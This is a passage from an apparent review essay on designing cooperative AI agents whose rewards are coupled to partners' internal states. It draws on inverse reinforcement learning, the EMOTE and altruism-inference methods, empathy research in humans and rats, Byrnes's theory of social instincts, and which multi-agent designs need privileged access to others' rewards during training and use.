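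Better expression-recognition software can't detect a feeling that the face doesn't show. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) applied a recent recognition model to passengers in its most critical test condition, in which an automated car drove dynamically and a pedestrian crossed its path. The model mostly found neutral faces, and the researchers concluded from the recordings that it had not missed any visible reactions. They also had to exclude some participants because glasses, a downward gaze or skin tone prevented the software from detecting expressions reliably.

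A helper trained on observers' labels is therefore coupled to how distressed people look. It will neglect those who suffer quietly, and a higher accuracy score against the same labels would not reveal the problem. Self-reports are a better standard, but people can report only what they notice and are willing to say. (In some settings the law restricts such systems however accurate they are.)

### Many motives for the same behaviour

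An observer can also infer internal states from actions instead of faces. Someone who walks through heavy rain to buy bread is probably hungry, whatever their face shows. Inverse reinforcement learning automates this kind of reasoning by looking for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour.

Usually, many internal states could explain the same behavior. If an agent walks from A to B, it may be drawn to B or repelled by A. A helper that assumed the first would bring the agent more of whatever is at B, even if the agent only needed to get away from A.

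A coupled helper needs to know the scale of its partner's rewards as well as the direction of the partner's preferences. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten leaves its best behaviour unchanged, so *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this ambiguity unproblematic. That is true for a machine that serves one person and has no needs of its own. But a coupled helper adds its partner's weighted reward to its own, so the scale affects whether it shares food. At a weight of 0.5, a partner's meal adds 0.5 to the helper's reward if the algorithm infers that a meal is worth 1 to the partner, and 5 if it infers 10. If the meal is worth 3 to the helper, it eats in the first case and shares in the second.

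Armstrong and Mindermann's main result concerns a deeper ambiguity. They split an agent into a reward function R, which holds what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all its biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Suppose a forager always takes the path that leads to food. At least three accounts fit:

- it wants food and chooses well;
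- it hates food and always makes the worst possible choice;
- it wants nothing and simply follows a fixed habit.

All three predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't distinguish between them. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer cannot identify the right account by choosing the simplest. The second account is the first with a minus sign on both the reward and the planner, so the two are about equally simple. The third is likely to be simpler than any realistic description of a human with human biases. The observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which are claims about what people want or how they go wrong that do not come from watching them. Because people often agree about when someone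 is acting irrationally, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must already share some of these assumptions.

The proof is a weaker objection to coupling an agent to someone's needs than to their rewards. A reward function is whatever best explains the person's behaviour, and here several reward functions explain it equally well. Energy, however, is a physical quantity. A doctor can check a guess about someone's blood sugar with a test, and the result doesn't depend on how rationally the person behaves. The ambiguity returns when the helper has to decide how much a need matters to the person, as with someone who is fasting by choice.

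### Assuming that others are like oneself

Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024) explicitly make such an assumption in *EMOTE*. They assume that for everything the helper values, the partner values something to a similar degree, though perhaps not the same thing. In their analogy, a person who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice understands someone else's enjoyment of liquorice by imagining that person eating chocolate.

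The helper already has an action-value function Q, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. When it sees the partner in some state, an "imagination network" alters that state as little as possible until the helper's own best action there would match what the partner did. A red pellet might become a green one, for example. The helper then looks up how much it would value the altered state, assigns that value to the partner, and works back to a reward:

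reward = Q(state, action) − γ · (best Q in the next state)

Because the helper uses its own Q-function to compute every value, the rewards it infers for its partner are on roughly the same scale as its own. This lets it compare the two when deciding who eats, but only by assuming that the scales match. A partner that wants its pellets twice as much as the helper wants its own will still appear to want them equally.

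In a game where the helper could take pellets that two other agents wanted, a selfish helper took an average of 2.38 and 1.66 per game. The better version of EMOTE took 1.75 and 1.08, which matched a version with a hand-written translation between pellets. The best older methods took about 1.9 and 1.3, but the difference between them and EMOTE is smaller than the margins of error.

EMOTE did better in a game where the helper could press a button to open a door that blocked one of the partner's pellets. Helpers using EMOTE opened the door in about 40% of games, compared with 17% for helpers using an older inference method and 9% for selfish helpers. But helpers using the hand-written translation, which correctly treated the button as useless to the partner, opened it in only 19%. EMOTE's imagination network sometimes turned the button into one of the helper's own pellets, because the partner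 kept walking towards the door behind it. EMOTE may therefore have helped more partly because it wrongly inferred that the partner wanted the button.

Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy fails when the partner's goals are more complex than the helper's or have no counterpart among them. The partner must also follow a fixed policy, and the helper receives the partner's own view of the game, as robots that share sensor data might. Like the self-decoder, EMOTE uses the helper to interpret its partner, but it requires the two to care equally strongly rather than to have the same body.

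### Separating wants from kindness

Inferring a partner's internal states gets harder when the partner is itself prosocial. A cook who passes the ingredients to a colleague may not enjoy cooking, or may enjoy it but let the colleague do it out of generosity. A helper that can't tell the difference will wrongly conclude that generous people want very little.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give conditions under which an observer can separate the two. They write agent i's total reward in a group of n as

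R_i = r_i + λ_i/(n−1) · Σ r_k,

where r_i is the agent's private reward, the sum runs over the other members, and λ_i is its altruism. A value of 0 means selfish, 1 means that others count as much as oneself, and negative values mean spite.

Different mixtures of private reward and altruism can produce the same behaviour in one group, so an observer needs to watch the same agents in different groups. If the cook is generous, her behaviour will change with what her current colleague wants, whereas a dislike of cooking will stay the same whoever she works with. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who sees every agent in two groups can recover each agent's altruism exactly and its private rewards up to an added constant, provided the change of group alters the effects of the agent's actions enough.

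The proof assumes that agents know one another's private rewards, are equally altruistic towards everyone, and play close to an equilibrium with a known amount of randomness. The last condition also fixes the scale of the rewards. An agent will rarely choose the worse of two options by accident if they differ greatly in value, so the frequency of its mistakes shows how much the difference matters to it.

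They then tested a practical method that does not require exact equilibrium play. In random three-player games, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with data from four different groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from only one. Random guessing would give an error of 1.

Villin and Dimitrakakis showed how such errors affect a helper in a simulated kitchen. Three slightly spiteful chefs, one rewarded for cooking, one for delivering meals and one for both, worked in pairs. The researchers inferred the chefs' private rewards, then replaced one chef with an AI partner that gave a chosen weight to the remaining chef's inferred reward. When the inference used all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards. With an older method that used only one pair, the AI partner was coupled to the wrong reward, so giving it more weight did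 not improve the chef's results and sometimes made them worse.

These chefs were simulated, and their rewards depended only on their actions and a state the observer could fully observe. A human cook's rewards also depend on how tired or hungry she is. If she stops cooking halfway through a shift, a method that assumes fixed tastes has to attribute her break to something visible in the kitchen.

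## What human and animal empathy responds to

Yoshida and Man based their first food-sharing world on experiments with capuchin monkeys, and their agents' rewards on homeostasis. These parallels support coupling to internal states only if human and animal empathy also responds to another individual's internal state. An animal's response has to begin with something it can see, hear or smell. The animal may respond to a cry because the sound itself is unpleasant, or because of what it infers from the cry.

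### Learning to value someone else's happiness

Associative learning could explain simply why people like to see others do well. If a parent smiles while feeding a baby, the baby may come to find the smile itself pleasant. A person who learned only this would be coupled to an outward expression. But people often show concern for others without any particular cue. In *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, Zhang and Hackel (2025) propose that people can attach reward directly to another person's mental state.

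Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care*, a press release from the researchers' university, describes the procedure used in four online experiments with 1,500 US adults. Participants watched a cartoon character go through everyday highs and lows, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell to show whether the participant had gained or lost something. For some participants the character's happy moments predicted gains, and for others they predicted losses.

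Participants who had gained from the character's happiness later reported more empathy for it in new scenes, even when those scenes brought no rewards. They also worked harder to earn rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, they chose gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like, and sometimes had to lose points to give it a card it liked. Participants who had learned to link the character's happiness with gains were more likely to choose that card despite the loss, or took longer to decide against it.

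Wachtel calls the effect "subtle but meaningful", and a study with 1,500 participants can detect differences that would be hard to notice in any one person. The comparison also doesn't show whether one group gained empathy or the other lost it, perhaps by coming to resent characters whose joy cost them money.

The new scenes are the best evidence that people had learned about a feeling. Playing with a dog and opening a present look different, so a participant who responds to both the same way has probably grouped them by how the character feels. This argument would be weaker if the character smiled in every happy scene. The cartoons made the feelings obvious, so the experiments tested what people do with an inferred state, but not how well they infer one.

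Happiness is an internal state, but it is closer to reward than to need, since people feel happy after a good meal and hungry when they need one. The experiments therefore suggest that empathy responds to something hidden inside the partner rather than to its visible signs, but they are no evidence that this hidden signal is need rather than reward.

### Separate signals for actions and outcomes

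Brain imaging can show whether people process another person's actions separately from the outcomes that person receives. Burke, Tobler and colleagues (2010), in *Neural mechanisms of observational learning*, scanned 21 people while they chose repeatedly between two abstract pictures. One picture gave a good outcome 80% of the time and the other 20%. Before choosing, participants saw either nothing about another player, the other player's choice, or both the choice and its outcome.

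Participants made better choices when they had more information. They copied the other player's choices on 66.4% of trials when they saw only those choices. Copying fell to 41.1% when they also saw the outcomes, presumably because they could then tell which choices were worth copying.

Burke and colleagues explained this with two prediction errors, each a difference between what the participant expected and what happened. Suppose a participant thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player will pick the picture on the left. The action prediction error is 0.2 if the player picks it and 0.8 if the player picks the one on the right. This error has no sign, because a choice is neither good nor bad in itself. The outcome prediction error is positive when the other player does better than expected and negative when the player does worse.

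Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the front of the brain, correlated with the action error, while activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down near the midline, correlated with the outcome error. The second result was statistically fairly weak and relied on a search limited to part of the brain. The ventral striatum, a deeper region, became more active when participants did better than they expected, but less active when the other player did.

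That reversal shows that a brain can learn from someone else's reward without responding to it as a reward of its own. This poorly matches a helper that simply adds its partner's reward to its own. The reversal does not prove that people enjoy others' losses, since activity in one brain region can have several explanations.

Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Simulate Others' Decisions*, asked whether people predict others' choices by using their own decision process to simulate them. The 36 participants first chose for themselves between two pictures that differed in their prizes and chances of paying out. They then predicted the choices of another player doing the same task, who was in fact a computer model, and earned a fixed amount for each correct prediction.

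Most participants were cautious with their own money and chose the more likely prize more often than was best, but they correctly predicted the choices of a player who was indifferent to risk. In a further experiment, they also adjusted their predictions for a cautious player. They were therefore not only putting themselves in the other player's place, because then they would have predicted their own choices.

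The model that best fitted participants' predictions used two errors. The first, between the other player's actual outcome and the one the participant expected, appeared in the same ventromedial region as errors about the participant's own rewards. The second, between the other player's actual choice and the predicted one, appeared in dorsomedial and dorsolateral regions. Participants thus started from their own way of valuing things and used the other player's choices to correct it. A self-decoder like the one Yoshida and Man built starts the same way but does not use the other's choices to make corrections.

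The correction does not always work. Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026), in *Deciding to simulate*, shifted participants' attitude to risk by exposing them to mostly high or mostly low probabilities. The shift carried over into their predictions about an average player and a cautious player, but not into their predictions about a player who liked risk. People may stop using themselves as a model when the other person seems too different.

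Later work supports the division between outcomes and actions. A review, *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, cites a meta-analysis in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected reward prediction errors for both self and others. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* reports that patients with injuries there learned less well from outcomes they watched. This suggests that the region is necessary for such learning, which imaging alone can't show.

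None of this shows which signal makes people care about others. Participants in both imaging studies used information about another player to earn more for themselves, which doesn't require being coupled to that player. If the same brain region handles one's own and others' outcomes, it could easily support coupling, but it could also help a gambler watch a rival in order to beat him.

There is also little evidence that caring more makes people better at learning for others. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* tested 1,188 people who learned on behalf of real people in need. Those with more empathic concern did slightly better across the three experiments combined, but experimentally changing people's empathy had no effect.

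### Rats that stop freeing their companions

In simulations, agents that observed a partner's need without being coupled to it did not help. To show that perceiving distress and acting on it can also be separated in animals, a study would have to find an animal that still perceives another's distress but no longer acts on it.

The closest candidate is an experiment in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues, 2016), in which rats were given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. Each rat spent an hour a day for 12 days in an arena with its cagemate trapped in a plastic tube. Slits in the tube let the two rats smell, hear and touch each other. The free rat could open the tube's door. Some trapped rats also opened it from inside, until the researchers blocked their access. If the door was still closed after 40 minutes, a researcher opened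 it halfway, and only openings before then counted.

Other free rats received salt water, nothing, or nadolol, which blocks some of the body's stress reactions but doesn't enter the brain. The researchers also tested separate groups with chocolate in the tube instead of a rat, to check that drugged rats could still open the door.

| Treatment of the free rat | Mean openings in 12 days, trapped cagemate | Mean openings in 12 days, chocolate |
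|---|---|---|
| No injection | 5.7 | Not tested |
| Salt water | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Nadolol | 4.3 | Not tested |
| Midazolam, low dose | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, high dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Rats on the high dose rarely freed their cagemates, although they did open the door for chocolate. Nadolol made no difference, so the drug probably acted in the brain rather than by calming the body. The low dose had much less effect. Rats on it opened the door about as often as rats given salt water but, unlike the control groups, did not get reliably faster over the 12 days.

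Whether a rat opened the door again the next day is more informative than the totals. After freeing a cagemate, uninjected rats did so again the next day in 78 of 81 cases, compared with 4 of 14 for rats on the high dose. The high-dose rats could open the door, but the result apparently gave them little reason to repeat it. A helper that lost its coupling to its partner would behave this way, because the partner's relief would no longer be rewarding.

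Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that a rat has to share the trapped rat's distress before it will help. The chocolate test supports this less than it seems to. It shows that the drug did not make rats too sleepy or clumsy to open the door, but drugged rats opened it for chocolate much more often than undrugged ones, so the drug's effects were not limited to social feelings. The drug may have made food more attractive or the tube less frightening.

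In another group, the researchers taped the door shut for 40 minutes and measured how much corticosterone, a stress hormone, the free rats produced while their cagemates were trapped. Over the next 12 days, the rats with the strongest hormone responses were the slowest to open the door, and the hormone accounted for about half of the variation in how quickly rats opened it. If shared distress motivated the rats and the hormone reflected that distress, the rats with the strongest responses should have opened the door soonest. Perhaps mild distress prompts a rat to act but strong distress makes it freeze or withdraw, or perhaps the hormone mostly reflected the rat's fear for itself.

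The parallel with mere observation is also incomplete. The researchers measured the drug's effect by whether rats opened the door, which can't distinguish a rat that notices another's distress but isn't bothered by it from one that doesn't notice. An experimenter can cut the coupling in an artificial helper and leave its input intact, as Sanyal did, but midazolam strengthens inhibition throughout the brain and may have affected the rats' perception.

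In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, 33 of 47 undrugged rats learned to free a trapped rat from a familiar strain, but only 5 of 24 learned to free one from an unfamiliar strain. Alarm calls did not differ between the two conditions, so the free rats probably had similar evidence of distress and responded to it differently. The coupling weight therefore seems to depend on who the partner is.

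Even so, rats may not be responding to an internal state. A rat might open the door to stop an unpleasant call or smell, or to gain a playmate. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour in ants that also covers rats, describes an experiment that ruled out the playmate explanation. Rats freed others from a pool of water even though the rescued rat went into a separate chamber where the two could not meet. But the review also describes rats that, after learning to free cagemates, kept opening empty tubes just as often. Habit may therefore explain some of the later openings in any experiment that runs for many days.

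Psychopathy is the usual human example of perceiving a need without being moved by it. On the common description, a psychopath can understand perfectly well that someone is afraid and use that knowledge to exploit them. This would be a closer match to observing without coupling than a drugged rat is, because the psychopath still understands what the other person feels. But the description only defines a split between understanding and being moved. To show that the split exists, a study would have to test the same people on how accurately they read others' feelings and how much those feelings move them, and find that only the second is impaired.

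### Does empathy come for free?

If people can perceive what others feel without caring about it, something has to link perceiving and caring in those who do care. Beren Millidge, a researcher who writes about brains and machine learning, thinks ordinary learning is enough (*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, 2023). A brain can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it has to learn a reward model, which predicts the reward of a new situation from its resemblance to familiar ones. If the brain represents "I am eating" and "you are eating" in similar ways, the model will predict some reward for both. A creature with purely selfish rewards would then feel a little pleasure when someone else eats.

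In *Against empathy-by-default*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on the brain, replies that this pleasure would not last. He compares tofu with feta, which looks similar. An adult who likes one doesn't go on liking the other by mistake, because the first bite corrects the error. Someone watching another person eat tastes nothing and stays hungry, so the same learning process should correct any pleasure he takes in watching.

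Under a simple learning rule, that could happen quickly. Suppose an onlooker at first expects a reward of 0.8 when a friend eats, but gets 0 every time and moves his expectation a tenth of the way towards 0 after each meal. After 20 meals he expects less than 0.1.

Some readers defended the original idea in the comments on Byrnes's essay. One argued that people predict others by simulating them with their own brains, and that a simulated feeling is still partly felt. Byrnes accepts that such simulation happens but denies that it supplies a motive. Another reader's example supports him. A player who makes a comeback can vividly picture the opponent's dismay and chuckle at it. Byrnes imagines a sociopath who sees someone punched, is briefly reminded of being punched, then notices that he isn't the one in pain and walks on whistling.

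A stronger objection is that other people's welfare often predicts one's own. A small child eats better when its parents are well, so experience would confirm its pleasure in their happiness instead of correcting it. Zhang and Hackel created this situation in the laboratory, and their participants came to care more. Byrnes answers that people drop habits once the reasons for them disappear. He avoided driving as a child, when it was illegal and dangerous, and started without hesitation when he was old enough. On this view, children would stop caring about their parents once they no longer depended on them.

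The experiments weaken his answer only slightly. Empathy for the character outlasted the rewards, but a few unrewarded scenes are very different from years of watching other people eat. Byrnes's learning argument is convincing. If nothing protects the spillover from correction, it should fade once others' happiness no longer brings rewards. He allows that evolution may have provided such protection, and his own theory is an attempt to identify it.

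### A reward triggered by a thought

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, learns from scratch during life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified by the genes and issues basic rewards for things like eating when hungry.

This division creates what he calls a symbol grounding problem. Genes can specify a circuit that reacts to a crude visual pattern such as a scuttling spider, but not one that reacts to the thought "my friend has lost her job", because each brain stores that thought in unlabelled connections it formed for itself. Yet the thought hurts, so some innate circuit must be able to recognise it.

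His solution has four steps.

1. Innate detectors respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". Through learning, the mere thought of someone comes to switch it on too.
2. A predictor learns from the person's own life how feelings go with thoughts about feelings. When she is in pain, the concept of pain is active in her cortex and the innate circuits register real pain, so the predictor learns to link the two.
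3. When she notices someone else, her attention leaves her own body for a fraction of a second. The feelings now represented in her cortex are those she associates with the other person, and the predictor passes them on to the innate circuits in terms they can use.
4. Because the "person" signal is on, the innate circuits treat the result as the other's pleasure or displeasure, and issue a reward or a punishment.

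The predictor updates only while a person attends to her own body, so it never learns that other people's pain doesn't hurt her. Learning this would remove the spillover Millidge describes.

The method closely resembles Yoshida and Man's self-decoder, but its input is the helper's own thought instead of the partner's outward expression. In *Social drives 1*, a 2025 sequel, Byrnes says that sympathy responds to the belief that a friend is suffering, even when the friend is far away. He uses the spider example to explain the advantage of responding to a belief. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, a person could solve the problem by closing her eyes.

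The size and sign of the reward also vary. A separate innate signal marks the other person as a friend or an enemy, and bodily arousal reflects how much is at stake in dealing with them. In the form used for artificial helpers, the sympathy term is roughly

a · f · p,

where p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how important the person seems. With a negative f, the same circuit produces spite. A helper with a fixed weight of 0.5 has nothing like this, although the rats that freed only familiar strains may.

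Since p is the helper's own estimate, sympathy can go wrong even when the coupling works. According to Byrnes, people may not think about the sufferer, may not see him as a person, or may wrongly believe that he is fine. They may also want for him what they would want for themselves. Because another's suffering is unpleasant to think about, sympathy rewards looking away as well as helping. Yoshida and Man's helpers could not look away, because their reward used the partner's expression at every step. Byrnes thinks people often keep looking because they want others' approval and because anxiety holds their attention.

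He traces the wish for approval to the same circuit. The "person" signal is strongest when someone turns to face us or says hello, which is usually when they are thinking about us. So part of what we learn to enjoy is their being pleased with us, rather than just their being pleased in general. An engineer who copied the circuit might therefore get a helper more motivated to please people than to meet their needs.

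### The evidence for Byrnes's circuit

Byrnes acknowledges that this account is speculative. In the 2024 essay, he calls his division of the brain "rock-solid in my mind", feels fairly good about the steps involving attention, and describes the particular social circuits as "oversimplified at best". He guesses that the "person" signal might be in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and that the predictor that detects others' feelings might be somewhere in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. He suggests testing the account by finding the brain's innate face detector, tracing its outputs, and studying their targets one by one.

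The 2026 version of the paper, a preprint, still presents the theory as a sketch built from established parts, such as visual detectors in the brainstem and learning in the amygdala. Evidence for the parts doesn't show that they form the circuit the theory proposes. The rats' helping is also weak evidence. Byrnes says it is compatible with his theory but doesn't require it, since a rat could have an innate liking for the squeaks of a happy companion.

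The theory can also accommodate a lot of contrary evidence. If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval, people with more of one should tend to have more of the other, but Byrnes's impression is that the two vary fairly independently. He attributes this to differences in how often people's circuits fire when others are thinking about them and when they are not. That may be right, but almost any mixture of the two traits would fit the theory unless someone measured the firing in those two situations separately.

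Byrnes's account makes one claim that behaviour could contradict. It holds that innate circuits can represent bodily states such as arousal and pain, but not things like saxophones or job losses. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can respond directly only to what someone seems to feel, not to what that person sees or thinks. On this account, the signal in human empathy is an internal state that the observer estimates. Again, that state is pleasure or displeasure, not a bodily shortage.

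A longer version of Zhang and Hackel's experiment could test Byrnes's theory against plain association. If people care about the character only because its happiness once brought them rewards, their empathy should fade over hundreds of unrewarded scenes. If the rewards led them to see the character as a friend, and an innate circuit now produces their empathy, it should last. Both groups of participants would need the same total winnings, because Byrnes also expects people to befriend anyone who brings them good things.

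## Where privileged access exists, in training and in use

People have to estimate what others feel, but most artificial helpers have received other agents' rewards, policies or energy levels directly from a simulator. Jaques and colleagues objected in 2018 that assuming agents can view and optimise one another's rewards "may be unrealistic" and prevents designers from training each agent independently.

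Hughes and colleagues had raised a similar worry. They decided against training every agent on the group's total reward partly because an agent in a realistic environment might lack access to that total, for instance "for privacy reasons". Yet their own agents see a smoothed reward for every player at every step. In a group of five, those separate rewards reveal how each member is doing, which the total does not, so privacy counts more heavily against the design they chose. Their main objection to training on the total still stands, that it assumes away the question they wanted to study, how altruism emerges in individuals.

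### What a policy needs after training

The objection that access to partners' rewards is unrealistic is strongest while an agent is learning. The reward only guides changes to the policy, so if the designer stops training and freezes the policy, nothing has to compute the reward. A helper that learned to clean the river in Cleanup by being coupled to its partners' rewards can keep cleaning without access to those rewards.

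Many learners have two parts, a policy and a critic, which is a network that estimates future reward. In one form of centralised training with decentralised execution, the critic takes in every agent's observations and actions during training, which improves its estimates, while each policy receives only its own agent's observations. After training, the designer discards the critic and keeps the policies.

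Freezing a policy removes the need for privileged access only if the policy never took the privileged signal as an input. Hughes and colleagues say their agents "observe" the smoothed rewards. If the agents use these rewards only to compute the penalties for inequality, they don't need them once frozen, but if the policy also takes them as input, each agent needs everyone's rewards for as long as it runs. Their formal description gives the policy only the agent's own view of the map, which suggests that a frozen agent doesn't need the rewards but doesn't prove it.

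Jaques and colleagues trained some influence agents with a learned model, and the policies of these agents take every other agent's latest action as input. After training, these agents therefore still need access to those actions, while an agent that was coupled to rewards may need only its own view.

A designer could also remove the energy signal after training a helper like Yoshida and Man's, but their helpers that never observed this signal fed their partner indiscriminately. Even after training ends, a helper has to observe or estimate its partner's need to time its help well.

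An agent that keeps learning after deployment still needs the social signal. Without it, the agent learns only from its own reward, and since cleaning earns no reward, further training would tend to push an agent that cleans back towards collecting apples. Its partners may also be changing. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) notes that when independent learners adapt at the same time, they often become greedy and defect on one another unless something changes their incentives.

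### When real partners differ from simulated ones

A policy trained in a simulator suits the partners it met there. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, show how badly cooperation can go with a different kind of partner. Their method is for two players and uses the agent's own reward and the partner's visible actions. The agent learns a function Q, which estimates its future reward for each pair of actions, and a model of how its partner will respond to each action it might take. It then scores its options by

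Q(s, a, b) + α · Q(s, b, a),

where s is the state, a is its own action, b is the partner's action and α is a weight. The second term swaps the actions, so the agent estimates how its partner will fare from how it would fare itself if it acted as the partner does. (The swap leaves the agent in its own position on the map, so it is a rougher guide in games where position matters.)

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round with α = 1, if the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 4 + 0 = 4. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating scores 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting scores 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates in both cases, as it would for any α above one third.

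This works well between two copies of the agent, which reached the best joint outcome in all three simple games that Morri and colleagues tried. But against an ordinary selfish learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent fixed in this cooperative mode averaged a payoff of 0.7 per round, while the learner averaged 3.7.

Morri and colleagues therefore added a hostile policy and a rule for switching between the two policies. The agent learns the hostile policy by reversing the sign of the second term. It keeps a running sum of how much worse off its partner's actions leave it than a cooperative partner's would. When the sum passes a threshold, the agent turns hostile for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again. The table shows the joint reward with a selfish partner that kept learning.

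| Game | Best possible | Two selfish learners | Switching agent, policies frozen | Switching agent, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

A frozen agent can thus cope with an unfamiliar partner if it can respond to what that partner does. But defection is easy to recognise in these games. In a small two-player version of Cleanup, the joint reward was 14 for two selfish learners. With a selfish partner, it was 16 for a switching agent and 18 for an always-cooperative agent. With five runs each and spreads of 2 to 5, these differences are weak evidence for either version of the agent.

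Morri and colleagues say that their method does not require access to the partner's policy. But one formula in their training procedure averages over that policy, so the claim holds only if the agent uses its own prediction instead.

### Learning without others' rewards

In an earlier design, an agent in use relies only on its own reward. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) had two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake, where neither could see the other. A young fish is worth 1, but if an agent leaves it alone, it swims across and matures into a fish worth 3 to the other agent. An agent whose partner takes the young fish notices only that few mature ones arrive.

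1. Two agents train together on their own rewards and learn to defect.
2. Two agents train together on the sum of both rewards and learn to cooperate.
3. The designer simulates many games, some between two cooperators and some between a cooperator and a defector, to find out how much reward a cooperating agent should have collected by each moment.
4. In the real game, the agent cooperates while its own total is above a threshold, and otherwise defects.

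The threshold is

T = (1 − α) · R_CC + α · R_CD,

where R_CC is a low but normal total for a cooperator with a cooperative partner, R_CD is the average total for a cooperator with a defector, and α sets how lenient the agent is. If these totals were 100 and 40 at some point in the game, an α of 0.05 would give a threshold of 97.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in games where long-run average rewards don't depend on the starting point, both agents eventually earn the full cooperative rate if the partner cooperates. A partner that keeps the agent below the threshold earns no more than it would if both defected. The method needs privileged access in training, because the second step uses the partner's reward, but it doesn't need that access in use.

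An agent that relies on rewards can be slow to detect a defector. In a version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the players do best jointly when nobody scores. A partner of the conditional cooperator earned 3.3 points more by cooperating than by defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer then replaced the 2-point penalty with a 10% chance of losing 20 points, which is the same on average. Now the partner gained 5.7 points by defecting, because a game often ended before the agent had lost enough points to detect the defection. When the agent instead judged the partner's actions by their expected effects, the partner still did better by cooperating, but this method requires the agent to observe those actions and predict their consequences.

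Conditional cooperation also has a limit that matters more for a helper, which is that the agent's own reward can show whether its partner is contributing but not how the partner is faring. A partner too badly injured to contribute looks just like a defector, so the agent would turn against it when the partner most needed help.

Mohamed and colleagues remove others' rewards from training as well. Each agent instead estimates them with a model of its own reward. They tested this in Escape Room, where an agent loses 1 for pulling a lever. If at least three of the five agents pull it at once, a door opens and each agent at the door receives 10. The highest possible total is 17, and selfish agents never pull the lever. Two versions of the method reached 17, because an agent that has left through the door can use its own reward to estimate what another agent gains by leaving.

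If an agent has never left, its model predicts no reward for others at the door, so the social term in its reward stays at zero. Mohamed and colleagues fixed this by adding the agent's estimate of the future reward it would get in the other's position. But when agents could see only part of the map in Cleanup and Harvest, the same addition made inequity aversion fail, even in agents that received true rewards. The method that changes how strongly training reinforces each action, without changing the reward, still supported cooperation.

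The method also worked when agents had different tastes. When two of the five Cleanup agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, self-referenced agents produced about as much as agents with access to true rewards, and the poorest agent was better off. No version, with or without true rewards, gave more apples to the agents that valued them more.

Mohamed and colleagues reduce privileged access but do not eliminate it. In training, each agent receives the others' actions and observations, so it sees the game from their positions, whereas a robot watching a person has only its own view. Demir and colleagues say their local version of inequity aversion removes direct access to "other agents' internal information", but each agent still receives the smoothed, rescaled rewards of the agents in view. The change limits whose rewards an agent can read directly, but those rewards are still internal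 information.

The table lists what each design needs to know about others beyond what the agent can see for itself.

| Design | While learning | After training, with the policy frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the partner's reward | The partner's reward | Nothing |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | Every player's smoothed reward | The same if the policy takes it in, otherwise nothing |
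| Local inequity aversion (Demir and colleagues) | Smoothed rewards of agents in view, and what they pass on about the rest | The same if the policy takes it in, otherwise nothing |
| Self-referenced preferences (Mohamed and colleagues) | Everyone's observations and actions | Nothing |
| Influence, basic version (Jaques and colleagues) | Others' policies and actions | Others' latest actions |
| Influence with a learned model (Jaques and colleagues) | Others' actions | Others' latest actions |
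| Choice and empowerment | Where the partner could go, from its policy, its past movements or a model of the world | Nothing |
| Coupling to energy (Yoshida and Man) | The partner's energy | Nothing for indiscriminate help; the partner's energy for well-timed help |
| Coupling through a self-decoder (Yoshida and Man) | The partner's outward expression | Nothing for indiscriminate help; the expression for well-timed help |
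| Conditional cooperation (Peysakhovich and Lerer) | The partner's reward and policy | Nothing, but the agent must track its own reward |
| Reciprocal Q-augmentation (Morri and colleagues) | The partner's actions | The partner's actions |

### From one operator's fleet to people

In a simulator, a designer can read every signal in the table. Some of this access carries over to a fleet under one operator. A company that runs fifty delivery robots wrote their reward functions, so it can send each robot the others' rewards, actions and battery levels, all in the same units. The robots can keep learning from these signals while they work. The main obstacle is the network, since a robot in a basement may lose contact. The local scheme of Demir and colleagues would suit a robot in that position.

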